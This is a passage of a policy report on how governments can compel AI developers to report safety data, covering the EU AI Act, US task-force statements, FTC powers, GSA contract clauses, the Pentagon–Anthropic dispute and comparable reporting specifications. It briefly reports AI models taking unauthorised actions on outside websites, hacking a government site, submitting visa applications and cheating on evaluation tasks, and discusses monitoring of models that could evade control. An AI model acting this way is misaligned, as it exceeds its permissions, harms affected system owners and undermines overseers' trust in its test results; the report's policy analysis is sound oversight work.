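Legislators writing a law of this kind do not have to foresee every question a regulator will ask. However, answers to questions written for one company are hard to compare with another company's, unless the AI Office sends the same list to everyone. The power was also slow to take effect. The EU AI Act entered into force in August 2024, its duties on general-purpose models began a year later, and enforcement began a year after that. OpenAI notified the EU authorities of the Hugging Face attack, although GovAI notes that the EU's rules do not require an independent outside investigation.

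China obtains data by controlling entry to its market. Under its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, a company whose public service could influence opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. A provider that finds illegal content must promptly stop it, correct the model and report to the authorities. Inspectors can ask it to explain its training data and algorithms, and regulators can suspend the service, a threat few companies will ignore. But the measures focus on content and public order, so the filings may contain little about whether a model could help build a weapon or escape its operator's control.

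### A demand with no statute behind it

The United States has no federal equivalent. The nearest substitute is a statement that the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force issued after Anthropic disclosed, on 9 October 2026, that its models had taken unintended actions on outside websites. In the statement, which Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) printed in full in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, the leaders said that all AI companies must "immediately disclose incidents involving their models", repair the harm and work with the owners of affected systems, and that they would not tolerate delayed notification. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, called the statement a rare attempt by the administration to gain more power over AI companies.

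The statement cites no statute. It mentions a memorandum of understanding with the leading developers, apparently the voluntary accord that their chiefs signed at the White House in September. It does not define an incident or set a deadline in hours. It names no penalty, so the government could not fine a company for breaching it, and a company that never signed the accord has not even made a promise. Eight days later Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and head of the Force, described mandatory reporting as something under consideration, according to MeriTalk, which was a more accurate account of the law than the statement gave.

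Companies still have practical reasons to comply. Clayton's fellow leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office; and Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War. Ferguson's agency can open investigations, and Michael's department is a large customer. A developer that hid an incident would risk its relations with all of them.

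The Force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted its charter. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) counts the Force's 120 days from that date, which would make its recommendations due around 12 February 2027. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), Michael's reporting process is meant to give early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (users tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). The members also commissioned a study of AI risk from the president's science advisers, but discussed no new laws or rules.

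The next day, three federal agencies published their voluntary practices on control incidents. Hoefer observes that these practices are narrower than the Force's demand, which also covers jailbreaks.

On 12 November Michael reported progress on national standards for incident reports, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. By then the task force had also started offering companies inducements by urging regulators not to punish those whose defences AI-driven attacks had overwhelmed, according to Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks*. On 3 December officials and the accord's signatories agreed dates for hiring auditors, adopting internal controls and convening board committees, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). CNA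 reported no deadline or penalty for incident notices from either meeting. Two months after the statement, companies faced only political pressure to report incidents to Washington.

### Investigations

The FTC can compel companies to answer written questions even when it does not suspect them of breaking the law, and to hand over documents when it is investigating unfair or deceptive practices. If a company refuses, the commission can ask a court to enforce the demand. An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September 2026 that the commission was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. The commission then took steps toward legal action over product safety, according to *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, an article in the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk News based on Bloomberg's reporting.

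In an earlier inquiry, the FTC sent orders about AI investments and partnerships to Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI in January 2024 and gave them 45 days to respond. Its staff published their report a year later. Because the commission can ask several companies the same questions at once, such an inquiry can produce comparable answers, unlike most incident reports. However, it covers only one period, and the commission usually cannot fine a company for unfair or deceptive conduct unless the company has already broken an earlier order or a specific rule.

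Kupor has also named the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices what companies tell investors, as a possible enforcer, according to The News International's *Scott Kupor reveals how the 'Super Intelligence' task force will push AI*. This may matter because Anthropic filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. A listed company must disclose risks that are important to its investors and can face lawsuits if it misleads them. But investors and safety officials need different facts, because a flaw that could help someone build a weapon might cost the company very little.

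### Proposals

California may extend its own law. On 18 November 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations from a group of experts he had convened, according to Random Lengths News, a Los Angeles-area newspaper. Under the recommendations, the state would set the minimum standards that companies now largely write for themselves, and would require independent testing throughout training and deployment. Companies would have to report more kinds of safety incident. The state could order the shutdown of a model in an emergency and cap the use of AI to design its own successors. Most of these changes need new legislation. Newsom has already signed two laws that set up independent organisations to assess AI systems and a public register of AI auditors, so some of the means of checking companies will exist before the new requirements take effect.

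Australia is planning a new AI regulator. After it emerged in September 2026 that an OpenAI model had hacked an Australian government website, the government ordered a review. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted all of its recommendations, according to Business Standard. Companies would have to notify the government of security incidents and allow independent evaluation of their models, and the regulator could impose "significant penalties". The review also proposed a criminal offence for a company that builds a model and fails to take reasonable steps to stop it doing harm, which would give developers a strong reason to keep records of their precautions. None of the leading developers is Australian, so the regulator's influence would depend on how much they want to do business in Australia.

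Anthropic has drafted a federal bill that would require developers to test their models, publish the findings and admit independent evaluators, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*. The government could block a release that posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of human control. California's definition of catastrophic risk uses the same figures. Anthropic may gain if its rivals have to bear costs it already bears, but the bill would also let officials block Anthropic's models. Several bipartisan bills in Congress would require audits and incident reports, and Tam notes that none has become law.

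### The argument over new rules

The Trump administration's case against new rules starts from competition with China. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the administration's July 2025 action plan called for removing "unnecessary regulatory barriers" so that American companies could move faster, and that at the unveiling of the industry accord in September 2026, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Kupor argues that slowing down would not stop adversaries, and that product liability and corporate responsibility laws already make developers answerable for harm. He also wants independent auditors whose work officials can check, and said the government would not "sit around and wait" for companies' assurances, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US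 Competitiveness*.

Legal experts quoted by The News International doubt that existing law is adequate, because legislators did not write product-liability or anti-hacking laws with AI models in mind. American anti-hacking law generally punishes people who break into a system knowingly or intentionally, but when an agent exceeds its instructions, it may break in without anyone having intended it. Product liability requires an injured party, and the 20 visa applications injured nobody. Both kinds of law also apply after the harm, so the State Department would not have learned what had happened through either.

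The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) raises a different objection, arguing that the administration has gutted the agencies that would have to oversee AI risks and that its conflicting impulses on regulation undermine trust in its oversight. The paper came out in June, before the Force existed, but the swing within weeks from "not optional" to liability relief fits its description of conflicting impulses.

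Kupor's point about adversaries is an argument against slowing development, but requiring incident notices would slow it very little. The better argument for waiting is that nobody yet knows how to define the incidents that must be reported. California wrote its definitions into law in 2025, and the following summer they failed to cover the attack on Hugging Face. A legislature can reduce the risk of such gaps by setting the duty and the penalty in the statute and letting an agency revise the definitions.

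Of these powers, only a statute has a chance of keeping the data coming when governments change. Information requests on the European model can then fill gaps in what a company sends. Emergency powers can cover the months before the statute takes effect, provided officials expect to lose them.

| Power | Whom it binds | What it can compel | Penalty | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, as used 2023–25 | Developers training above 10²⁶ operations; owners of very large clusters | Training plans, security measures, test results | Up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both | First reports in three months; ended after 15 months |
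| US state laws | In California, developers at 10²⁶ operations or more, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Incident reports, safety frameworks, summaries on internal use; in Illinois, annual audits | California: up to $1 million per violation. New York: up to $3 million for repeat violations | California since January 2026, New York from January 2027, Illinois audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Developers at 10²⁵ operations or more whose models are on the EU market | Documents, answers to questions, access to models, incident reports | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Two years from entry into force to enforcement; requests can now go out at any time |
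| China's generative AI measures | Providers of public services in China | Security assessment, algorithm filing, notice of illegal content | Up to suspension of the service | Filing comes early; notice is prompt |
| Super Intelligence Force statement | All AI companies, according to the Force; no statute cited | Immediate notice of incidents and repair of harm | None specified | Same day |
| FTC investigation | Most companies doing business in the US | Written answers and documents | Court enforcement; fines mainly for breaking later orders | 45 days for answers in the 2024 inquiry, a year for the report |

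## Putting safety reporting into contracts to buy AI

An agency that buys AI can require safety reports in the contract without waiting for a new law, and it can withhold payment or stop using the product if the reports do not arrive. American agencies can now work from two memoranda from the White House budget office and one standard clause. Officials wrote these mainly to protect government data and keep chatbots politically neutral, but several of the terms also produce evidence about safety.

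### The rules in force

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, sets purchasing policy for federal agencies. OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), usually cited as M-25-22, covers an AI purchase from market research to the end of the contract. It includes instructions on monitoring performance and avoiding dependence on a single vendor.

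OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), or M-26-04, followed in December 2025 and covers large language models, the kind of model behind chatbots. Any new solicitation or order for one must include contract terms on accuracy and political neutrality. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procedures, according to the news site ExecutiveGov. The Department of Energy (2026) made the requirements mandatory in its own purchasing in May, including at the agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons. M-26-04 expires on 11 December 2027, according to Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*. Contracts that run past that date should therefore state the terms in full instead of referring to the memo.

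The standard clause comes from the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies can order from. GSA has published three versions. The first, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), appeared in March and drew heavy criticism from industry, partly because it banned AI components made or controlled by foreign companies. GSA published a narrower draft in June, received more than 75 comments and issued the current text on 28 September. The official copy is in memo RGO-2026-01, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

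The clause took effect on 19 October (MeriTalk, *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*). It is a class deviation, like the Pentagon memos that replaced parts of the defence purchasing rules, so it remains policy until GSA rescinds it or turns it into a regulation. GSA has promised a formal rulemaking but had set no date when Will (2026) reported on the text in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. The clause is therefore not a final rule, despite the title of Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026).

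GSA puts the clause in its new solicitations, and its contracting officers may add it to existing contracts. It applies only if the government is buying a product in which a language model is a material feature and government data goes into the model or comes out of it. The clause doesn't cover a contractor's use of a chatbot in its own back office.

### What an agency can ask for

Under M-26-04, agencies request at least the seller's acceptable use policy, its model, system or data cards (a developer's descriptions of a model, its data and its testing), guidance for users and a way for users to send feedback. They may also ask about training, model evaluations, company-level controls and changes that third parties have made. An agency could use the question about evaluations to request safety test results, such as whether the model helps users plan a cyberattack, although OMB had neutrality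 in mind. It can also make the answers a condition of payment and grounds for ending the contract. OMB told agencies not to demand model weights or other sensitive technical data, according to Federal News Network's *OMB sets procurement guardrails for buying AI tools* (2025).

Hickok (2026), writing in Lawfare, criticises M-26-04 for letting vendors evaluate themselves. The GSA clause partly addresses this. It lets the government run automated assessments of the model for bias, truthfulness, safety and other factors the government chooses, and suspend use at any time. Agencies usually test the model with its safeguards on, so they measure the product as sold. Results from the developer's own tests without safeguards are still worth requesting because they show how much the product's safety depends on those safeguards.

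The clause sets a separate deadline for each kind of notice. Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) lists most of these deadlines, and Will reports the seven-day rule.

| Event | Notice to the contracting officer |
|---|---|
| Seller adds or replaces a model | 30 calendar days in advance |
| A change materially weakens safety limits, or makes answers more biased or less accurate | Within 7 calendar days |
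| The model's maker announces that it will retire the model | 5 business days after the maker's notice |
| Seller materially violates the clause | 72 hours after the seller has actual knowledge |
| Security incident that may affect government data | 72 hours after discovery, then daily until resolved |

A seller must give a month's warning of a new model, but it can weaken the safeguards on the existing model and tell the agency within a week. The seller also judges whether the weakening is "material", and two companies may judge differently. An agency can settle this by attaching a fixed set of test requests to the contract. Suppose a model refuses 970 of 1,000 harmful requests before an update and 940 afterwards. Its failures have doubled from 30 to 60, and the contract could define any doubling as material, regardless of the seller's judgment.

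The incident term resembles the defence rule on cyber incidents and, like that rule, requires evidence to be preserved for 90 days. Reports that a seller already files under other federal cybersecurity rules can count as notice if they contain substantially the same information and the contracting officer receives them at the same time. The June draft would have required notice of any incident at a company handling government data. The current text covers only incidents that affect a model used for the contract and may compromise government data.

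The 20 visa applications would not have met that condition, because the State Department received them from models under test and was not a customer for those models. An agency that wants to hear about such events needs a contract term covering unauthorised actions by any version of the model it buys, including versions under test.

The clause is weak on logs. If a system works through intermediate steps, such as searching documents or acting on a website, the seller must provide a summary of the steps it records and an audit trail that the agency's software can read. But the clause's definition of government data excludes metadata and logs, so the agency does not own them. The 90-day preservation duty applies only to incidents that somebody has already noticed. When Anthropic widened its search in 2026, it found a January break-in months after it happened, which a company that routinely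 deleted its logs after 90 days could not have done. The clause also requires sellers to permanently delete government data, including backups, when the contract ends, unless the contracting officer directs otherwise in writing. An agency that may need to investigate later should set a minimum retention period at the start, perhaps a year, and suspend deletion of anything relevant to an open question.

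Audit rights need similar additions. According to Wiley, contractors show compliance through records of their own checks, the terms they impose on subcontractors and signed statements from those subcontractors. None of these lets an official check a reported test score against the transcripts behind it. A stronger term would let the agency, or an assessor it names, see the records behind a sample of reports, under a duty of confidentiality.

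Passing contract duties down to suppliers is hardest to get right because agencies often buy a model through a cloud company or a software firm. The June draft would have extended the clause to the whole supply chain, including developers with no direct government contract (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026, *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*). Bruce Andrews of the chipmaker Nvidia objected that duties "should follow the data, not the model’s authorship". GSA largely accepted this, and the clause now covers only subcontractors that handle government data.

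Placing reporting duties on the company that handles an agency's data makes sense for protecting the data, but it is a poor way to collect safety evidence. A cloud company may run a model under licence on its own servers, so the developer never handles the agency's data. The cloud company must then give notices about a model it did not build, while the developer, which knows why the model changed, may have no duty to the agency. BSA, a software industry association, complained that most of the duties in one draft concerned things only the original developer controls. BSA had an interest in the matter, since its members would have had to comply, but the complaint is fair. A better term for safety data would require the reseller to obtain from the developer, before the sale, test results for the version on offer and a commitment to give advance notice of changes and prompt notice of serious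 incidents involving the model.

### Where commercial AI differs from a weapon

The Pentagon's reporting system rarely suits the purchase of a chatbot. When the Pentagon pays a company to develop an aircraft, earned value measures the company's progress against a plan and budget. A commercial AI developer has already built its model with investors' money and its own revenue, so earned value has no planned work left to measure and detailed cost reporting has no government-funded development to cover. Both could still help if an agency paid a developer to build something new, such as a model for the agency's secret networks.

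Sellers of commercial AI often charge by use, so the bill shows how much work the system did, a figure that defence hazard records lack. The buyer can use it to turn a count of errors into a rate. Two serious errors in 100,000 requests is 20 per million, while two in 10 million is 0.2 per million. An agency can ask for the number of requests alongside every count of errors at almost no cost to the seller.

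Defence contracts can give the government rights in technical data it paid a company to create. Under the GSA clause, the government owns its inputs, the model's outputs and any custom additions built only for the government. The seller keeps its tools, its analytics, the underlying model and the data its service generates. An agency therefore cannot rely on ownership to get safety records later. Its contract has to list each report the seller must deliver and state which other agencies may read it. If the contract does not permit sharing, a warning sent to the Department of Agriculture might never reach CAISI.

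The Pentagon also writes the specification for a weapon, whereas an agency buying a chatbot chooses from products that developers designed for millions of customers. The military's standard breakdown of a weapon into parts is therefore no use here, and officials are unlikely to be able to tell a developer how to design its model. The data item description would still work, because it standardises only the report. A one-page description of a model-change notice could require the version number, date, reason for the change and test scores before and after. Every seller could supply this information, and GSA could attach the same page to every order.

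Rules for buying commercial products restrict what goes on such a page. Part 12 of the federal purchasing rules directs agencies towards terms that are normal in the market, and agencies generally receive only the technical data that a seller already gives other customers. TechNet (2026), a technology industry association, argued that a clause overriding sellers' standard terms is incompatible with this approach. According to Mondaq, GSA kept the override but added that the clause supplements the government's standard commercial terms and does not replace them. Sellers will probably keep raising the conflict.

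An agency can weaken the objection by asking for documents that developers already produce for California and the EU. Providing a copy with trade secrets removed is much closer to normal business than writing a report for one buyer. The copy may not cover everything the agency wants to know, but it takes the seller little effort to provide, and the agency can compare it with copies from other sellers.

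To inspect AI systems, officials need access through software, so that they can run their own tests on each new version and request a sample of the records behind a report. The Pentagon's resident inspectors would learn little about a language model by walking around an office, and a developer with many thousands of customers will not host inspectors from each one.

Hazard assessments should also name the model version, and a material change to the model should reopen them. An aircraft's design changes slowly, through steps that the buyer follows, but a developer may update a hosted model many times during a contract. The clause gives the agency notice of some changes but no veto, and a hazard assessment of version 4 may no longer be valid once version 5 replaces it. The defence scale for the severity of harm still works, since a wrong benefit payment and a leaked medical file differ in severity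 whichever model caused them.

### How much the seller stands to lose

A weapon maker may sell a product to only one government, so a threat to withhold payment can do it serious harm. The threat is weaker against a frontier AI developer. In 2025 the Pentagon made awards of up to $200 million each to leading AI developers. In May 2026 Anthropic said its annual revenue rate, which projects recent sales over a full year, was more than $47 billion.

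- One award as a share of annual revenue = $200 million ÷ $47 billion = 0.43%
- Revenue per day = $47 billion ÷ 365 = about $129 million

If the Pentagon had spent the full $200 million award in a single year, it would have given Anthropic about as much as the company earned in a day and a half. Over two years, the award would have been about 0.2% of Anthropic's revenue each year. The true share may be lower, because $200 million was the most the Pentagon could spend and Anthropic claimed a revenue rate of at least $47 billion a year. It may also be higher, because that rate is Anthropic's own projection.

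Penalties are also small relative to the developer's revenue. GSA capped a seller's liability for the cost of removing a system at 25% of the order after a termination for the seller's fault. On an order as large as the Pentagon award, that would be at most $50 million, or 0.1% of the developer's revenue rate. Agencies together would have to buy about $2.35 billion of such a developer's services a year, nearly 12 times the award, to account for 5% of its revenue. Agencies that negotiate separately have little chance of getting a developer to accept a term it doesn't want, which is a good reason for them to use the same clause.

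Besides revenue, federal customers give a product credibility, and defence contractors may stop using a model that the Pentagon rejects. A small software firm that resells AI models and earns most of its income from federal contracts will probably accept whatever terms GSA sets. But the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) objected that most contractors integrate models they do not control and cannot make the developers disclose anything. The companies that depend most on government business therefore tend to have the least safety evidence to report.

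### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The 2026 dispute over autonomous weapons and surveillance tested this leverage. The Pentagon reportedly gave Anthropic an ultimatum to let it use Claude for "all lawful purposes", according to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*. Anthropic refused to lift its limits on those two uses. The contract was worth a fraction of 1% of Anthropic's revenue, so the company could afford to lose it.

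The government did more than cancel the contract. On 3 March the defence secretary barred Anthropic's products from the department's supply chain under two statutes, and the administration told all federal agencies to stop using them. The Pentagon also asked some contractors to certify that they were not using Claude. Three days after the ban, GSA published the first draft of a clause that gave the government a licence for "any lawful Government purpose". GSA narrowed it in June, as Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) reports. For a short time, the term that Anthropic had refused looked likely to become standard for civilian purchases too.

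Anthropic sued over both bans. On 27 August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, ruled that the first was "unlawful retaliation" and that the company's products posed no meaningful threat to national security (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The statute behind that ban concerns the risk that an "adversary" might compromise a military system. Under the ruling, the Pentagon can still stop buying Claude and choose another supplier, according to the newsletter Popular AI (2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

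On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second ban by two votes to one under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which covers risks from "any person", hostile or not. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains how the statutes differ. The majority found that the ban resulted from Anthropic refusing a contract term and was unrelated to its public statements on AI safety. It also found that the Pentagon's failure to follow the procedures the law requires before a ban was a harmless error.

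The evidence before the appeals court was thin in places. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes two episodes. Researchers at one agency had put questions to Claude that it would not answer, and Anthropic had claimed that its terms of use ruled out a possible military operation. The government feared that a model might refuse to cooperate during a live operation and cost lives. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the deployed model, and Anthropic had already resolved the refusals. The majority still thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. The dissenting judge would have required malicious intent. By mid-November Anthropic had challenged the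 ruling.

Neither side could make the other accept its terms. Anthropic could turn down the Pentagon's money, and the Pentagon, unlike a private customer, could restrict defence contractors' purchases from Anthropic. After months of litigation, the Pentagon had a ban but had not won the use of Claude that it wanted.

The case concerned permission to use a model, not the supply of safety data, so it is only indirect evidence about reporting. A developer would probably agree more readily to send an agency test results than to lift a restriction it considers a matter of principle, because it would give up much less. If it refused, the September ruling might not help the agency. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* explains that the court focused on a supplier's power to deny or limit functions that the government considers necessary. Withholding a test report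 does not stop the product from working. A ban is also a poor way to obtain reports, because a company with no contract has no contractual duty to send any.

The ruling may also make developers more careful about what they tell a government customer. The judges accepted past refusals by the model as evidence of risk, even though the company had fixed them. A seller that must report each change in its model's behaviour could reasonably worry that the government will use those notices to justify excluding it. The GSA clause requires notice when a seller weakens its safeguards, while the Pentagon objected to safeguards it considered too strict, so a company selling to both might struggle to tell which changes would count against it. Agencies could reduce this worry by promising in the contract that a prompt, accurate notice will not by itself be grounds for exclusion.

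### Speed and coverage

Contracts can get safety data to agencies quickly. GSA's clause took effect about seven and a half months after the first draft, even though GSA rewrote it twice. The EU took two years to begin enforcing its AI Act after the Act entered into force. An agency that needs a term sooner can negotiate it into its next order, and it can correct a badly drafted term when the contract comes up for renewal. It can also stop using a product without going to court, so its threat to do so is credible even when the contract is worth little.

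The arrangement is easy to undo, since GSA can rescind its clause without a vote in Congress, and a contract ends when the agency stops buying. A bigger problem is that a contract for a chatbot doesn't cover the developer's unreleased models. A developer could agree to report on those too, but an agency that provides 0.4% of its revenue lacks the leverage to require it. Contracts are therefore suited to collecting evidence about the products agencies use, such as error rates, changes to safeguards and incidents involving government data. Officials need a statute to get data on unreleased models and from companies that sell the government nothing.

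Contracts also leave a gap when an agency uses an open-weight model, which anyone can download, and runs it on its own computers without buying anything from the developer. No seller then has to notify the agency when researchers find a flaw, and the agency has to do the testing itself.

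## Specifying regular reports that can be compared

An agency that can require regular reports must still decide what goes in them. Current schemes mostly specify the topics and let developers choose how to measure them. Two companies can therefore each file a complete report that gives officials very little to compare.

### The EU's form and its model report

Developers that sign the EU's code of practice keep two documents on each of their most advanced models. The shorter one, the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, has fields for the model's name, version and release dates, any earlier model it derives from, its architecture and size, its training data, and the computing power and energy used in training. Several fields have a recommended length, such as 20 words on architecture and 400 on the training process.

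Other items must be reported to a set precision, which depends on who will read them. The AI Office can see training computation to two significant figures, while national authorities see only the order of magnitude. A model trained with 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations and one trained with 3 × 10²⁵ would therefore look the same to a national authority.

The form has no field for the results of safety tests. Some of its figures are also hard to compare because the form specifies their unit but not how to measure them. For example, each developer reports how much computation a model needs to run using a test task and hardware that it chooses and describes. Two companies that choose different tasks are therefore measuring different things in the same unit.

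According to the European Commission's *Transparency Chapter*, developers send in information from the form when the AI Office requests it, not on a schedule. The Office must state the legal basis and purpose of its request and ask only for the items it strictly needs. Developers must keep superseded versions of the form until ten years after the model's release on the market, so an investigator can later reconstruct what changed and when.

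The longer document is the Safety and Security Model Report, which a developer must give the AI Office by the time it puts a model on the EU market. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* allows only redactions that national security law requires. The developer must explain why it considers the model's risks acceptable, how much safety margin it has allowed, and what conditions would invalidate this explanation. It must also describe how it has used the model internally and how it plans to develop the model over the next six months.

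The rules on test results are the strictest in any current scheme. For each relevant test, the developer must report the tasks, the scoring, the methods testers used to draw out the model's full ability, and the differences between model versions and test settings. It must also compare the risk when safeguards are in place to the risk from the model at full ability, and attach any available reports from outside evaluators or justify not having used one. But the reporting rules don't specify which tests to use, so two developers can both comply even if one measures hacking ability with a public set of tasks and the other with a private set.

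### California's frameworks and summaries

Under California's SB 53, large developers must update their published safety framework every year, according to the law firm ZwillGen (2025). The framework covers topics such as how the company assesses catastrophic risk, works with outside parties and protects its model weights. It describes the company's plans, so it contains no results that officials could track from quarter to quarter.

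Large developers send regular data to the Office of Emergency Services in summaries. The statute, as Kodama and Chen quote it, requires "a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use". The summary is due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies in writing. The law sets no length, format or list of measurements, so one developer could send two pages each quarter and another could send 40 pages a year without either obviously being in breach.

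Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that neither California's law nor the EU code specifies what a developer should disclose about its internal use of models. Both the law and the code cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and models that evade human control. California adds models that commit crimes on their own, such as extortion or theft, and the EU adds harmful manipulation. A developer that wanted to send the same report to both California and the EU would have to cover all five risks.

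### The G7 questionnaire

In February 2025, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) launched a voluntary questionnaire based on the G7's Hiroshima process code of conduct for advanced AI. CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* lists its subjects, which include risk identification, information security, governance, labelling of AI-made content and safety research. The answers are public, and organisations are encouraged to update them yearly.

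The OECD's *The G7 Hiroshima AI Process* promises "transparent, comparable information" about how companies manage risk. The answers are comparable in that every company gets the same questions. But the questions concern a company's practices, so two developers can both reply that they test for dangerous abilities without revealing which has the more dangerous model. A new agency could still use the answers to learn what companies regard as normal practice before it writes binding rules.

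Participation has been modest. The first round produced 25 reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, and *Hiroshima AI Process*, a page by the AI policy group CAIDP, still listed 25 reporting organisations in May 2026. The OECD has since opened a second version to a wider range of organisations, including companies that only use or supply AI systems. That may bring more reports, but a questionnaire that suits a small software firm cannot cover the testing of a frontier model in much detail.

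### Reports on internal use

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to fill the gap in the California and EU rules. It proposes one report on internal use that would meet the requirements of California, New York and the EU. The report would centre on a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that using the model inside the company is acceptably safe.

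The report covers two dangers, a model that misbehaves on its own and an employee who misuses or steals a model. For each, the developer presents evidence on means, motive and opportunity. For a misbehaving model, evidence on means includes its scores on tests of software engineering and hacking. Evidence on motive comes from experiments that appear to the model to be unmonitored. Evidence on opportunity covers which systems the model can reach and how often the company's monitoring catches a model that testers have told to break the rules. If a developer can no longer argue that its model is too weak to do harm, it must rely on the evidence about motive and opportunity.

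Delaney and colleagues also say that a developer should give the strongest arguments against its own conclusions, state its uncertainty, explain why it left out any evidence, and attach the prompts, software and scoring criteria behind each test. Without an explanation, a reader cannot tell whether the company omitted evidence deliberately or forgot to run a test. The material on employees would go to the regulator in a separate confidential annex, because describing a company's defences against insiders would help an insider get around them.

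The rule on which models to report weakens comparison between companies. It covers a model only if it poses more risk than any model the same developer has released. Suppose two companies use equally capable models internally, but the first has released a model of that strength and the second has released only a weaker one. Only the second would have to report, although the internal risks may be the same. Delaney and colleagues partly address this by recommending at least a brief report on any model above California's computing threshold. To compare companies, an official would need results for the most capable internal model at each one, regardless of what the company had released.

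Charnock and colleagues take a different approach and list specific questions about models that do sensitive work inside a company, whether or not the public can also use them. The questions include how long the models run without human steering, what share of changes to the training software a human expert reviews, and what share of the company's internal computing goes to these models. The last of these can be in computing operations, processor-hours or tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and the choice makes a large difference. Take an internal model that produces 10% of a company's tokens but needs ten times as much computation per token as its other models:

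- Share by tokens = 10%
- Share by computation = (0.1 × 10) ÷ (0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1) = 1 ÷ 1.9 = 53%

Both answers are honest. A regulator that adopted the question would have to pick one unit.

### How honest figures diverge

Two correct figures for the same model can differ widely. METR estimates the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by the hours a skilled person would need. In June 2026 it published three estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. They differed because METR used different rules for scoring runs in which the model cheated. The estimate is lower when those runs count as failures than when they count as successes.

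The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, or roughly four and a half doublings. Anthropic wrote the same month that these task lengths were doubling about every four months. At that rate, the choice of scoring rule shifts the result by as much as a year and a half of progress. METR did not consider the estimates robust, but a developer asked only for a "time horizon" could have reported any of them. The number of runs in which the model cheated is also useful to safety officials in itself.

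The harness, meaning the software around the model in a test, can matter as much as the scoring. In September the ARC Prize Foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, interactive puzzles that people can solve completely. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view during a long task. The foundation treats the lower score as the like-for-like figure, which is the right one for ranking companies, but an official who wants to know what Astra can do with its developer's best tools needs the higher one.

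Developers also measure the automation of their own work in different ways. Google reports the share of its new code that AI writes. Anthropic reports the share of its merged code, meaning code accepted into its codebase, and put it above 80% for May 2026. These measures could be nearly the same or quite different, depending on whether "new" includes drafts that engineers rejected or leaves out rewrites of old code. Anthropic also estimates how much of its AI research its model Claude "leads", using ratings made by its own models, and the figure for August was 26%. An official who saw only the code figure would think Anthropic's research was mostly automated, while the 26% figure suggests that people still led most of it.

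### A minimum specification

None of these differences would have misled a reader who knew how each figure was produced. An eight-field specification for every reported score is enough to provide that information.

The *model version* must identify exactly what the testers ran. The EU form accepts a hash (a code computed from the model's files, which changes if the files do) or, for an online service, the service's web address. A developer can replace the model at an address without changing the address, so a hosted model also needs a dated snapshot. The report should also give results with *safeguards* on and off, since staff or a thief could use the model without them.

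When a developer has its own tools, the *harness* field should contain two scores, one with a common harness and one with the best harness the company uses. The number of *attempts* matters because a model that usually fails a task may succeed if it keeps trying. If a model solves a task 20% of the time and its tries are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. An attacker who can check whether an attack has worked can try ten times, whereas a doctor asking a question usually relies on one answer.

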